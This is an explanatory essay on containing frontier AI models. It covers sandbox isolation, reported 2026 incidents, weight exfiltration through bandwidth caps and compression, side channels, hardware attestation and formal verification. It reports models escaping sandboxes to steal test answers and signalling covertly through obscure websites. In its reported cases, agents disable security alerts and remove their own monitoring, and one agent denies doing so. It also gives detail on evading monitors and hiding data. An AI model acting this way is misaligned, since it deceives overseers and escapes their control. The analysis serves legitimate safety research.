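Some defences apply equally to people and models. An air gap, for example, blocks the same connections whoever tries to use them. Others, such as vetting by interview and restrictions on where someone may work after leaving the company, have no obvious equivalent for a model. If a model wrote the code, the rule that enclaves run only tested and signed code relies on a hidden inability premise, that the model cannot write a flaw subtle enough to pass review. Thiergart and colleagues worry about inputs designed to fool AI code reviewers, and say the best available ways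 to detect malicious data are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries.

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues noted that GPT-4 seemed far from being able to steal its own weights. This is much harder to say of a model that can take over a simulated corporate network. Gekker and colleagues include among the most cost-effective research priorities the study of AI systems attacking the infrastructure that runs them, which suggests that developers don't yet understand the threat well. Thiergart does not think any design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she supports strong containment because it would give people time to find something better.

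A developer could partly restore the premise by keeping its most capable model away from security work and from the wider network. The draft includes one way to do this, in which the model sends only high-level experiment plans out of the enclave and less capable models carry them out. But the developer would then lose some of the better model's benefit, and the model could still influence the people who have to read its plans.

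### Harm without theft

Even perfect weight security would not stop someone from misusing a model through the developer's website, a danger RAND excludes from its scope. A model could also sabotage research or attack other computers from the servers where it is supposed to run. Clymer and colleagues spell out the reasoning behind Anthropic's 2023 commitment and conclude that models able to copy themselves are likely to be safe if their weights are secure and the developer monitors their actions on its servers well enough. The monitoring condition is a safeguard argument, so it has its own capability threshold.

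Someone might also obtain similar capabilities without access to the weights, for example by training a new model on the old one's outputs or by learning the developer's secret methods. Thiergart notes that such a secret can be just a few lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that these ideas are spread across code, messages and people's heads, and that some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Securing the weights cannot prevent this, so a rival could build a comparable model without the safeguards, and the first developer's safety case would not apply to it.

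## Restricting tools and network access

Securing a model's weights doesn't stop it from doing damage from the servers where it normally runs, so developers also limit what it can reach. They run it in a sandbox, give it only certain tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and restrict its network connections. If a model has no way to affect anything outside its own computer, its skill at hacking should not matter. Isolation therefore seems to provide evidence of safety that doesn't weaken as models become more capable. In 2026, several companies learned how well their isolation worked.

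### Absent and guarded means of action

A means of action is **absent** if no connection exists that would allow it, and **guarded** if a connection exists but software blocks it. Internet access is absent on a computer with no network hardware and guarded on a computer behind a firewall (a program that decides which traffic may pass). Neither computer can load a forbidden web page today, so a simple test gives the same result for both. But a model that finds a flaw in the firewall can get out through it. The disconnected computer has no firewall to attack, so a model there would need to find another path or get a person to connect the computer.

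Removing a tool makes an action absent only if the remaining tools, in any combination, cannot reproduce it. If a developer removes a model's email tool but lets it run code on a networked machine, the model can write its own email program, so sending email is at best guarded rather than absent. Absence is hard to confirm because a more capable model can find combinations of tools that its developers did not think of.

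"Read-only" access to the web can still let a model send information out or change something on a server, because fetching a live page requires sending a request. Reading a stored copy of the page from a local disk sends nothing outside.

Removing some connections and guarding the rest lowers the risk that a model gets out, but the risk still rises with the model's capability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sandbox has 20 guarded connections and that a model has a 3% chance of getting through each, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. For a more capable model with a 10% chance per connection, it is about 88%. If the developer removes 15 of the connections, these figures fall to about 14% and 41%.

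### The three premises of isolation

An argument that isolation keeps a model from causing harm outside its sandbox needs three premises:

1. The developer knows every channel through which the model could affect the outside world.
2. The barrier on every closed channel holds.
3. Whatever passes through the permitted channels is harmless.

None of these mentions capability, but each can rely on a hidden inability premise.

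The first premise relies on a list of channels that may be incomplete. An inspector can confirm that a computer has no network cable, but no inspection can confirm that it has no channel of any kind, because computers affect their surroundings in ways their designers did not plan, including through side channels such as timing and power use. Unless someone can prove that the list is complete, the premise assumes that the model cannot find a channel the developers missed.

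When a channel is guarded, the second premise depends on the model being unable to find a flaw in the guard. An absent channel has no guard to defeat, so the premise depends only on the channel staying absent. Someone might add a connection by mistake or for convenience, much as the workers at Tokaimura switched to the wide mixing tank. A model that configures its developer's networks might also add one itself, or a model that talks to the people who configure them might get them to add one.

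The developer can't avoid the third premise, because a model with no permitted channel is useless. Developers usually support the premise by having people or other models check the model's output. This assumes that the model cannot produce something that looks harmless to the checkers but isn't, such as code with a subtle flaw or a persuasive case for giving it more access.

The absence of a connection is evidence that the model does not act through that connection while it remains absent, and this evidence does not weaken as the model becomes more capable. The claim that an isolated model is safe is broader and needs the other premises as well.

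### Boxes and oracles

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) raised concerns about the permitted channels. He considered keeping advanced AI systems in a simulated world from which no information leaks out. He concluded that a leakproof arrangement would be impossible or at least pointless, because a system is useful only if people can observe it, and what they observe will affect what they do. He also thought that a sufficiently intelligent system might work out enough about human psychology to persuade people to let it out.

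Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They judged it generally safer than an AI that is free to act, but still dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who question it. The little evidence about this at the time included informal role-playing games in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI in a text chat and sometimes persuaded the other player to release him.

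In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy treated isolation as a computer security problem, building on Butler Lampson's 1973 work on stopping a program from leaking the data it handles. He defined the AI confinement problem as preventing a system from exchanging information with the outside without authorisation, through any channel, intended or covert. He proposed tightly restricting how people could communicate with the system, and hoped that confinement might delay harm while people benefited from the system's answers.

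These writers had superintelligent systems in mind. The models that escaped in 2026 were much less capable. They escaped because the first two premises failed, and they did not need to persuade anyone to release them.

### The failures of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in involving tens of thousands of automated actions. Five days later OpenAI announced its own models were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and another model that OpenAI called "even more capable".

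OpenAI had been testing the models without their usual guardrails because it expected them to stay in the sandbox. They escaped by exploiting a software vulnerability, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Fortune reported that they did so to steal the answers to the test. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* adds that OpenAI's agents also used obscure websites to communicate with one another during this period.

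On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cyber tests. *When a frontier AI model breaks the law, who is accountable*, by the security company Forescout, reports that the models accessed credentials and live company data, and that a malicious package they published ran on 15 outside systems. In one search for a target, they scanned roughly 9,000 addresses before compromising one. Kovacs, an editor at the trade site SecurityWeek, reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident, and that all of Anthropic's and Meta's cases involved tests by Irregular, the firm that also assessed Astra. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Irregular's misconfigurations had let models reach the internet during some evaluations.

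OpenAI tightened its own environments during part of the summer. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it barred frontier models in its research clusters from any work where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later restored a more restricted way of running code. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it hardened its systems and attacked them to look for weaknesses.

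Even so, on 20 September a misconfigured network service let a model in training get out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and question an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems raised a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer picked it up three minutes later. But the model carried on for nearly two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models until 1 October.

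### Human error and model skill

Anthropic's incidents began with human error. The tests were supposed to keep the models off the internet, but the settings allowed access. A much weaker model in the same environment could probably have reached the internet too, though it would have been less likely to break into three organisations once online. The evidence for isolation was wrong from the start, and would have been wrong for almost any model.

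The July escape depended more on the models' skill. Forescout describes the flaw as a zero-day vulnerability, meaning that the people responsible for the software did not know about it. The models had to find an opening that nobody had left on purpose or through a careless setting. The same sandbox might have held a weaker model indefinitely. If so, its record of containing models was evidence of safety only up to some level of capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level as two signs of growing risk.

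In the September lapse, people made a configuration error that left a route to the internet open. They had blocked the obvious routes, so the model had to find the one they had overlooked. It is unclear whether an older model would have found it.

Developers can catch configuration errors, unlike unknown flaws, by comparing a system's settings with what they intended. Correcting an error works against strong and weak models alike. But large systems always contain some errors, and a more capable model will probably find more of them. The evidence that a sandbox will hold would therefore weaken as models improved, even if configuration errors were its only flaws.

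AISI's incident was different because AISI was not relying on isolation to prevent it. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and later found that they had taken unauthorised actions, including trying to introduce a vulnerability into an open-source project. The third premise failed here because the agents' actions through a permitted channel were not harmless.

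### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI's frontier models now train in what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of indexed and stored web content, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The models still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but these are not connected to the live internet, and agents can communicate only with those they have permission to contact. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, though OpenAI did not specify what those safeguards would be.

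Anthropic had acted first. About two weeks earlier it had cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Clubic.

Replacing live pages with stored ones removes an outside connection rather than guarding it, because a model no longer needs one to learn how to browse. But the environment as a whole is not air-gapped. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that, according to OpenAI, complete isolation is not feasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. Researchers also still direct their experiments remotely.

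After July, OpenAI reduced the number of connections to the training environment but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Each of these services had a legitimate purpose and looked much less dangerous than a web browser. But when OpenAI had its own models attack the environment, they found flaws in almost all of the services and used them to gain limited forms of internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions, but it has no guarantee that a stronger model won't find more flaws.

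OpenAI reported that the attacking agents in the exercise found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents*, 2026). This is encouraging, but much weaker than a claim that no route exists. A stronger model might easily use a route that was difficult for these agents, or hide what it was doing. OpenAI acknowledges that future models may discover weaknesses it does not know about.

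OpenAI's stated requirement is similarly limited. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the company says it must always be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining unauthorised, "arbitrary" access to the live internet. The model that got out in September had only limited access, so it is unclear whether this would have violated the requirement, even though OpenAI considered it serious enough to stop training.

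On 18 November, OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk*, writing that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone. It combines sandboxing with alignment work, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. The emphasis changes over a model's life. During research, OpenAI mainly tries to contain the model. When its own staff use the model, the company tests alignment and watches behaviour closely. After release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

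Adding layers of safeguards makes sense because an attacker then has to defeat more than one, but the benefit is smaller if the same increase in capability weakens all of them. A model good enough to escape a sandbox may also be good at recognising alignment tests and keeping its plans out of its written reasoning.

A model with access to the right code can also switch off a layer. In early October, during ordinary programming work at OpenAI, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol disabled alerts meant for the security team. An Astra agent removed its own monitoring component and then denied having done so. According to Clubic, OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. Neither agent needed a new kind of attack. The second premise of isolation is that barriers stay in place, but here the models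 were working on the software that provided one.

### What isolation costs

Clymer and colleagues rated isolation low on scalability because most useful work requires contact with the world. A model that cannot send a message, change a live database or look up today's prices cannot replace many office workers. OpenAI's Dots, an agent that browses the web and operates apps for its users, would be useless without network access. An argument that a model is safe during training because it is isolated therefore stops applying at release, when the company gives the model the connections it used to block.

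Isolating models during training also places a burden on developers, which depends on how complete the isolation is. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Such a company would also work more slowly while its competitors' models stayed online, and it would still be exposed to the effects of those models.

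An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI made a related complaint in September. People told the engineer to unplug the models in five to ten comments under almost every post. But training needs access to many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments involved. Every new tool may require another connection, and every change could introduce a mistake. The engineer still thought the problem was tractable.

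OpenAI now says that training and "most evaluation" do not need the live internet. This addresses the objection that a model must be online to learn to use the web, although OpenAI has not shown how well its offline environment substitutes for the live internet. It does not address Adler's point, which was about physically disconnecting the data centres. OpenAI avoided many of the drawbacks he described by leaving its researchers connected, so some channels are still guarded rather than removed.

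Stricter isolation during a test can make the test weaker evidence about a model's abilities or propensities, so some evaluations may need an exception. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that testers need to get as close as possible to the real threat to learn what a model can do, and that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. His company sells such tests and its errors contributed to the incidents, so it has an interest in the outcome of this debate, but the concern is reasonable. If a model fails an attack only because a simulated network lacks some feature of real ones, its developers might wrongly conclude that it is harmless. A stored copy of the web may also give a capable model another clue that it is in a test, which would make its good behaviour there less informative.

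### The channel to people

Even if a developer removed every network connection and found every side channel, people would still read the model's output. In the SL5 design where a model sends out only high-level plans, staff still have to decide whether to act on them. Those staff connect the isolated model to the outside world, so the barrier always depends on their judgment.

If a model is more persuasive than the red team, the red team's failure to manipulate staff is weak evidence that the model would fail too, as Dassanayake and colleagues argue.

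A model that beat human experts in tests of persuasion, such as winning debates or raising money, might still fail to persuade a security engineer to break a rule. The engineer may be trained to resist manipulation and may need a colleague's approval. But a model working inside a company can talk to the same people for months, learn what convinces each of them, and gain their trust by being helpful. It could also recommend a network change for a plausible reason rather than ask to be released, and if two people have to approve the change, the same well-written recommendation might convince both. Such test results wouldn't prove that a model could escape a well-run facility by persuading staff, but they would make it much harder for a developer to rule this out.

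Developers can protect people from persuasion by limiting how much information a model can send them, which is close to what Yampolskiy had in mind. Suppose people write four possible answers to a question and the model can only pick one. Each choice carries two bits of information, and the model cannot add an argument of its own, however persuasive it is. If people have checked that acting on any of the four answers would be acceptable, the worst the model can do with a single choice is pick the worst of the acceptable answers. The evidence for that narrow claim does not depend on the model's capability, provided that the check was correct and the model has no other way to send information.

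Restricting a model to picking from a list gives less protection as the number of questions grows. A thousand choices among four options can carry 2,000 bits, enough to encode a 250-character message to someone who can see the record and knows the code. A series of individually acceptable choices can also lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved in advance. The restriction also rules out most of what companies want from a frontier model, because a model that only picks from a list cannot write software or design an experiment.

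## Physical and hardware limits

Physical limits are the clearest candidate for safety evidence that does not weaken as models become more capable. A slow cable can limit how much data a model sends to other computers, just as a menu of fixed answers limits how much it can tell people. However well a model reasons, it cannot send more data through a link than the link can carry, and it cannot run without chips and electricity. If a link carries at most one million bits per second, that remains true when a more capable model uses it. It is harder to show what such a limit implies about safety.

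### Copying the weights through a slow link

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending a full copy at 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days. If a thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, sending them takes about 23 days.

If hardware limits a link to one million bits per second, no person or model can send data through it any faster. The evidence for that claim doesn't weaken as models become more capable, so S(c) is flat. The claim that nobody has copied the model also assumes that a working copy can't be much smaller than the original. People learn how far weights can be compressed by trying, so this assumption depends on the skill of whoever does the compressing.

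Companies already compress models by a factor of two to four when they run them, and they can't go much further because the compressed model has to work immediately. Brown, Rivera and colleagues point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a thief can compress a model further and repair the damage later. They compressed a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, to just over one bit per parameter and then trained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6%.

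Researchers conclude that thieves could compress model weights 16 to 100 times, relative to storing them at 16 bits per parameter. The upper end is less certain because part of the evidence for it is how accurately the researchers could reconstruct the weights of larger models, which doesn't show that a repaired copy works.

Brown and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that a theft succeeds. If defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day and it takes T days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The table applies this formula to the trillion-parameter model, with an invented p of 2%.

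| Bits per parameter | Data to send | Time at 1 megabit per second | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 × 10¹² bits | 93 days | 15% |
| 2 | 2 × 10¹² bits | 23 days | 63% |
| 1 | 10¹² bits | 12 days | 79% |
| 0.16 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits | 1.9 days | 96% |

A more skilled thief would presumably also face a lower p. If the cap only gives defenders time to notice the theft, the argument still depends on how good they are at noticing.

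### Caps with and without detection

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues specifies hardware that limits the outbound data rate from each weight enclave so strictly that copying the weights would take unacceptably long even if nobody detected the theft. It does not set a rate, which would depend on the model's size and the threat. For a model with a trillion parameters, a cap of about 3,200 bits per second, or 400 characters of plain text, would make a copy at one bit per parameter take ten years. That is faster than anyone can read, but it is very little for a company running thousands of experiments. The draft suggests ways to send less data, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combining results inside the enclave and sending out only the summary.

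The specification assumes that the protected model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and it calls for other controls where this is not so. The assumption may well be false for a public chatbot. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, at 500 words a page. At six characters a word and 8 bits a character, that is 240,000 bits. Ten million such users would need 2.4 × 10¹² bits a day, so a link just wide enough to serve them could carry the fourfold-compressed model out in about 20 hours.

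Compression can also help the defender. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly and then used a language model to encode them efficiently, which shrank them to about 3% of their original size. If the chatbot company compressed its answers this way, it could lower its cap about thirtyfold, and the 20-hour theft would take about four weeks.

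The limits Anthropic has described rely more on detection. In May 2025, when it tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict how fast data can leave the systems holding its weights. Security systems could then block unusually heavy traffic as a possible theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights without being noticed first. In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic called the control experimental and wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks.

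By February 2026, Anthropic was describing its bandwidth limits as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", a much weaker claim than that theft was impossible. The limits were still on the company's list of ten security measures in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps.

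Anthropic has since moved some way towards isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments to learn how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. However, it had not concentrated on giving the prototypes matching physical security, so they are better evidence of how isolation affects productivity than of how much protection it provides.

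### What a small message can do

Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, a model can send out a one-megabyte message in eight seconds. One megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words of plain text, enough for a set of stolen passwords, a working cyber-attack or a long argument addressed to someone outside. The cap limits only the amount of data, and a more capable model can probably do more harm with the same amount.

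A cap on outbound data gives almost no protection to an encrypted copy that is already outside the enclave. Staff carry encrypted storage devices between SL5 enclaves, and anyone who gets hold of one needs to steal only the key, rather than a terabyte of data. The key is typically 256 bits long, and the 1-megabit-per-second link could send it in less than a thousandth of a second.

Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a few bits can achieve. They gave problems to Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and let it ask the larger Opus ten yes/no questions before revising its answer, so Haiku received only ten bits from Opus per problem. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

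The control experiment weakens this result as evidence against containing a model with a narrow channel. When Haiku answered its own questions, it improved nearly as much on several benchmarks as when Opus answered them. On grade-school maths it recovered 19% of the problems without Opus and 23% with it, and on a competition maths test it did slightly better alone. Most of the improvement on these two tests came from giving Haiku another chance to think. Opus helped most clearly in geometry, where the recovery rate rose from 28% to 37%. Ten bits from a stronger model can be useful, but the experiment does not show that they usually carry much of its ability.

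### Other paths out

A bandwidth cap has to cover the total flow out of the building, because a thief with ten links at 1 megabit per second each can copy the uncompressed weights in about nine days. A thief can avoid the cap altogether by carrying the weights out on a storage device. A one-terabyte drive that a courier delivers in ten hours moves data at an average of about 220 megabits per second. The physical limit covers only the network, so encryption, searches and the rule that two people must be present have to protect against theft using storage devices.

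In Brown and colleagues' scenario, a thief hides pieces of a model's weights inside ordinary answers to fake customers. Anthropic has built a prototype that could make this harder by checking that outputs come from a specific set of weights. An intruder who altered answers on their way out would risk being caught. The check would not reveal a message that the model itself had hidden in its choice of words, because the answer would still come from the right weights.

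### Chips that report what they run

A bandwidth cap is a simple rule that hardware can enforce. More elaborate proposals would have chips restrict which software runs, who can read the weights, or how much training someone does.

Many of them build on the **trusted execution environment**, a protected part of a processor that keeps its code and data from the rest of the computer, including from the computer's owner. Such environments usually offer **attestation**, in which a chip produces a signed report of what it is running. The process goes roughly like this:

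1. The manufacturer places a secret signing key in the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. It signs the fingerprint with the key.
4. A person or program elsewhere checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If everything matches, they can send the chip something sensitive, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

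The fingerprint works the same way however capable the model is. But the attestation report identifies the software without showing that it is safe, so a chip running a dangerous model can still produce a valid report. The argument also depends on the signing key staying secret and, as with everyday ciphers, on nobody finding a way to break the signature scheme.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. It would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could inspect, encrypt and sign everything that passes between them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would wipe the secrets inside, including the signing key, and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of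 tiny fuses.

The guarantee processors are meant to let rival companies or states check each other's promises without seeing each other's secrets. For example, the processors could combine their records to confirm that a model's training used fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. They could also enforce rules. Weights might leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, readable only by approved devices with the required safeguards. A chip might stop working if it has not installed a firmware update within, say, three months. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner or to a group of states acting together.

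These guarantees differ in how much they depend on the model. A count of arithmetic operations is correct however capable the model is, as long as the counter works. A rule that stops training when a model passes a test of dangerous abilities is more fragile, because the hardware could prove that the test took place and report the true score, but the model might have underperformed on purpose. Petrie and colleagues say that making such tests reliable for models trained to do badly on them is a very difficult open problem. They also note that the device cannot detect what people do with its results. For example, it cannot distinguish a search for software flaws meant to repair them from one meant to exploit them.

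In one scenario, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the latest AI programmers write the software that checks the rules, and that other AIs use at least as much computing power to scrutinise it. If the models that write and review the code are among those the system has to constrain, the guarantee rests on an unstated assumption that they are unable to subvert the code, as does the SL5 rule about tested and signed code. Proofs about the code could reduce the reliance on this assumption.

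The proposal is also years from completion. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support less sophisticated rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers options ranging from new hardware inside the chip to retrofits and changes to firmware or software alone. The quicker options give up some of the benefits of a physical guarantee. In an early deployment, a locked room with seals, sensors and cameras might serve as the enclosure.

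### Gaps in current chips

Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips do not meet SL5's requirements. Their main example is Nvidia's Blackwell, whose memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's central processor. Under the draft, the AI chip should control both directly. A flaw in the central processor could therefore expose the weights even if the AI chip works as designed.

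Current chips also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks. An attacker who controls the order of a chip's permitted operations can use them to move secret data somewhere readable, even if each operation is harmless on its own. A developer who approves each operation separately would miss this. One remedy, from a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, is to have the chip's firmware check the whole sequence of tasks. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of those leaks data. The draft leaves open whether either approach is feasible for the work companies need to do, including training.

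Chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks, which is the most important gap for a physical guarantee. Researchers have published several such attacks on trusted execution environments since 2025. In broad terms, someone with access to the server attaches a device to the connection between processor and memory, then observes or manipulates the encrypted traffic. Some of these attacks recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can forge a report that an unprotected machine is protected, so a single compromised chip can undermine reports that appear to come from elsewhere.

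A model would need a person or a robot to carry out this kind of attack, so the hardware may be more secure against the model than against the people who own the building. Any weakness against owners is a problem for Petrie and colleagues' proposal, in which the owner may be a state that wants to break the rules. It is less of a problem for a developer that trusts its own staff, although a persuasive model could recruit one of them.

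Tamper protection addresses these attacks directly, but it has to cover more than the place where a chip keeps its keys. Data must be unencrypted while the chip computes with it, so the draft extends the protection to the computing cores and the chip's memory. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time.

### Side channels

Even a chip that nobody has tampered with can leak information through how long it takes to run a program. For example, a program might check an eight-letter password by comparing it with a guess one letter at a time and stopping at the first mistake. It then takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker who can measure this difference tries up to 26 first letters, keeps the one with the slowest response, and repeats the process for each remaining letter. This finds the password in at most 208 guesses (8 × 26),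 out of about 209 billion possible passwords.

A password checker can accept the right password and reject all others, as its designers intended, and still leak information about the password through how long each comparison takes. The designers specified its inputs and outputs but not its timing. A real chip also draws power, heats up, makes noise and gives off radio waves, and any of these can vary with the data it is handling. Designers can close a leak of this kind, called a side channel, if they know about it, in this case by making every comparison take equally long. But a claim that a device leaks nothing covers only the physical behaviour that its description includes.

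A model could also use such effects deliberately. Its calculations affect how much power its chips draw, so it might alternate between hard and easy ones to send a signal to someone with a meter on the power supply. The SL5 draft calls for shielding and conditioned power, but leaves open how strong the shielding around the racks should be and how to separate protected areas that share power, cooling or fire suppression.

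Limits on how much data can leak are especially useful here. At one bit per second, sending the trillion-parameter model through the power supply would take more than 30,000 years, even at one bit per parameter. A developer who could show that all the unplanned channels together were this slow could rule out theft of the weights without listing the channels. However, a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes at the same rate. The developer would also still have to show that no unidentified channel is faster, which is difficult.

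### Compute and power

A model cannot run on a chip that has no electricity, but this helps only if someone cuts the power in time and there are no copies elsewhere. When an OpenAI model got out of its training environment in September 2026, staff took nearly two and a half hours to stop it, long enough for a 1-megabit-per-second link to carry about a gigabyte.

Chips have a maximum number of operations per second and a fixed amount of memory, which limits how many copies of a model can run at once. Neither the maximum speed nor the amount of memory depends on how capable the model is. But people want to know how much the model can accomplish with that hardware, and this changes as methods improve. For example, ten terabytes of memory holds at most ten copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, but forty with fourfold compression.

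The same problem affects limits on training. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states could promise not to train any model with more than a certain number of operations. If training methods became twice as efficient every year (an invented rate), then after five years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that would need 3.2 × 10²⁷ today, even if the hardware enforced the limit perfectly. The claim that nobody can train a dangerous model under the limit is therefore valid only up to a certain level of training efficiency.

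Capable models may well speed up that improvement. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI as soon as early 2027. If so, a model confined to a fixed number of chips could help find ways to do more with them.

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but current chips use far more energy than that minimum requires. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum called Landauer's limit. A current AI chip uses roughly 10⁻¹² joules per arithmetic operation. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could become several hundred thousand times more efficient before reaching the limit. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of operations a task needs, and Landauer's limit does not restrict that.

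Regulators could respond by lowering the permitted number of operations as methods improve, and the updatable firmware in Petrie and colleagues' design would make this fairly easy for the chips it covers. But regulators would have to know how efficient the best methods had become, including any that a company or state was keeping secret. Petrie and colleagues also expect their hardware to govern only the most compute-intensive AI development, because determined groups will always be able to find some chips without it. As efficiency improves, those chips can train and run models that once required a large, regulated data centre.

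## Formal proofs about software and actions

The OpenAI models that escaped from their sandbox in July 2026 used a previously unknown software flaw. Formal verification can rule out some flaws of this kind in advance. Engineers write a specification of what the software should do, then produce a machine-checked mathematical proof that the software, as modelled, meets it. The proof covers every input the software could receive, including those only a very capable attacker would think of, so this evidence seems not to weaken as models improve.

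### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Suppose a small program passes a requested speed to a motor and replaces any request above 100 with 100. The specification is that the motor never receives more than 100. If the request is a 64-bit whole number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible requests, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A proof needs only two cases. If the request is at most 100, the program passes it on unchanged, so the motor receives at most 100. If the request is above 100, the motor receives exactly 100. Every request falls into one of these cases, so the motor never receives more than 100, no matter who chooses the number or how clever they are.

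Proofs about real software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, too many for people to check reliably. Engineers write them with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic.

Suppose the claim is that a piece of code meets a given specification. A working checker will never accept a proof of a false claim, so the denominator of S(c) is close to zero and S(c) is very large. The attacker's skill does not affect this ratio, and the skill of the proof's author could affect it only if they exploited a bug in the checker to get a false proof accepted.

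Years of testing and review don't give the same assurance as a formal proof. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites a flaw that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, one of the most security-hardened operating systems. An attacker could remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The flaw was 27 years old, so OpenBSD's reputation had been evidence of security only against attackers below some level of skill.

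### The seL4 kernel

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides what other programs may do. The most thoroughly verified one is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of C code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4's developers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct, and nine improving their tools. The proof came to about 480,000 lines, or about 48 for each line of code.

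In 2009 the developers finished proving that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. For some processors they later proved that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They also proved several security properties, of which integrity is especially relevant to containing a model. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains integrity as a guarantee that a component, whatever it does, cannot modify data unless the system's access policy allows it to.

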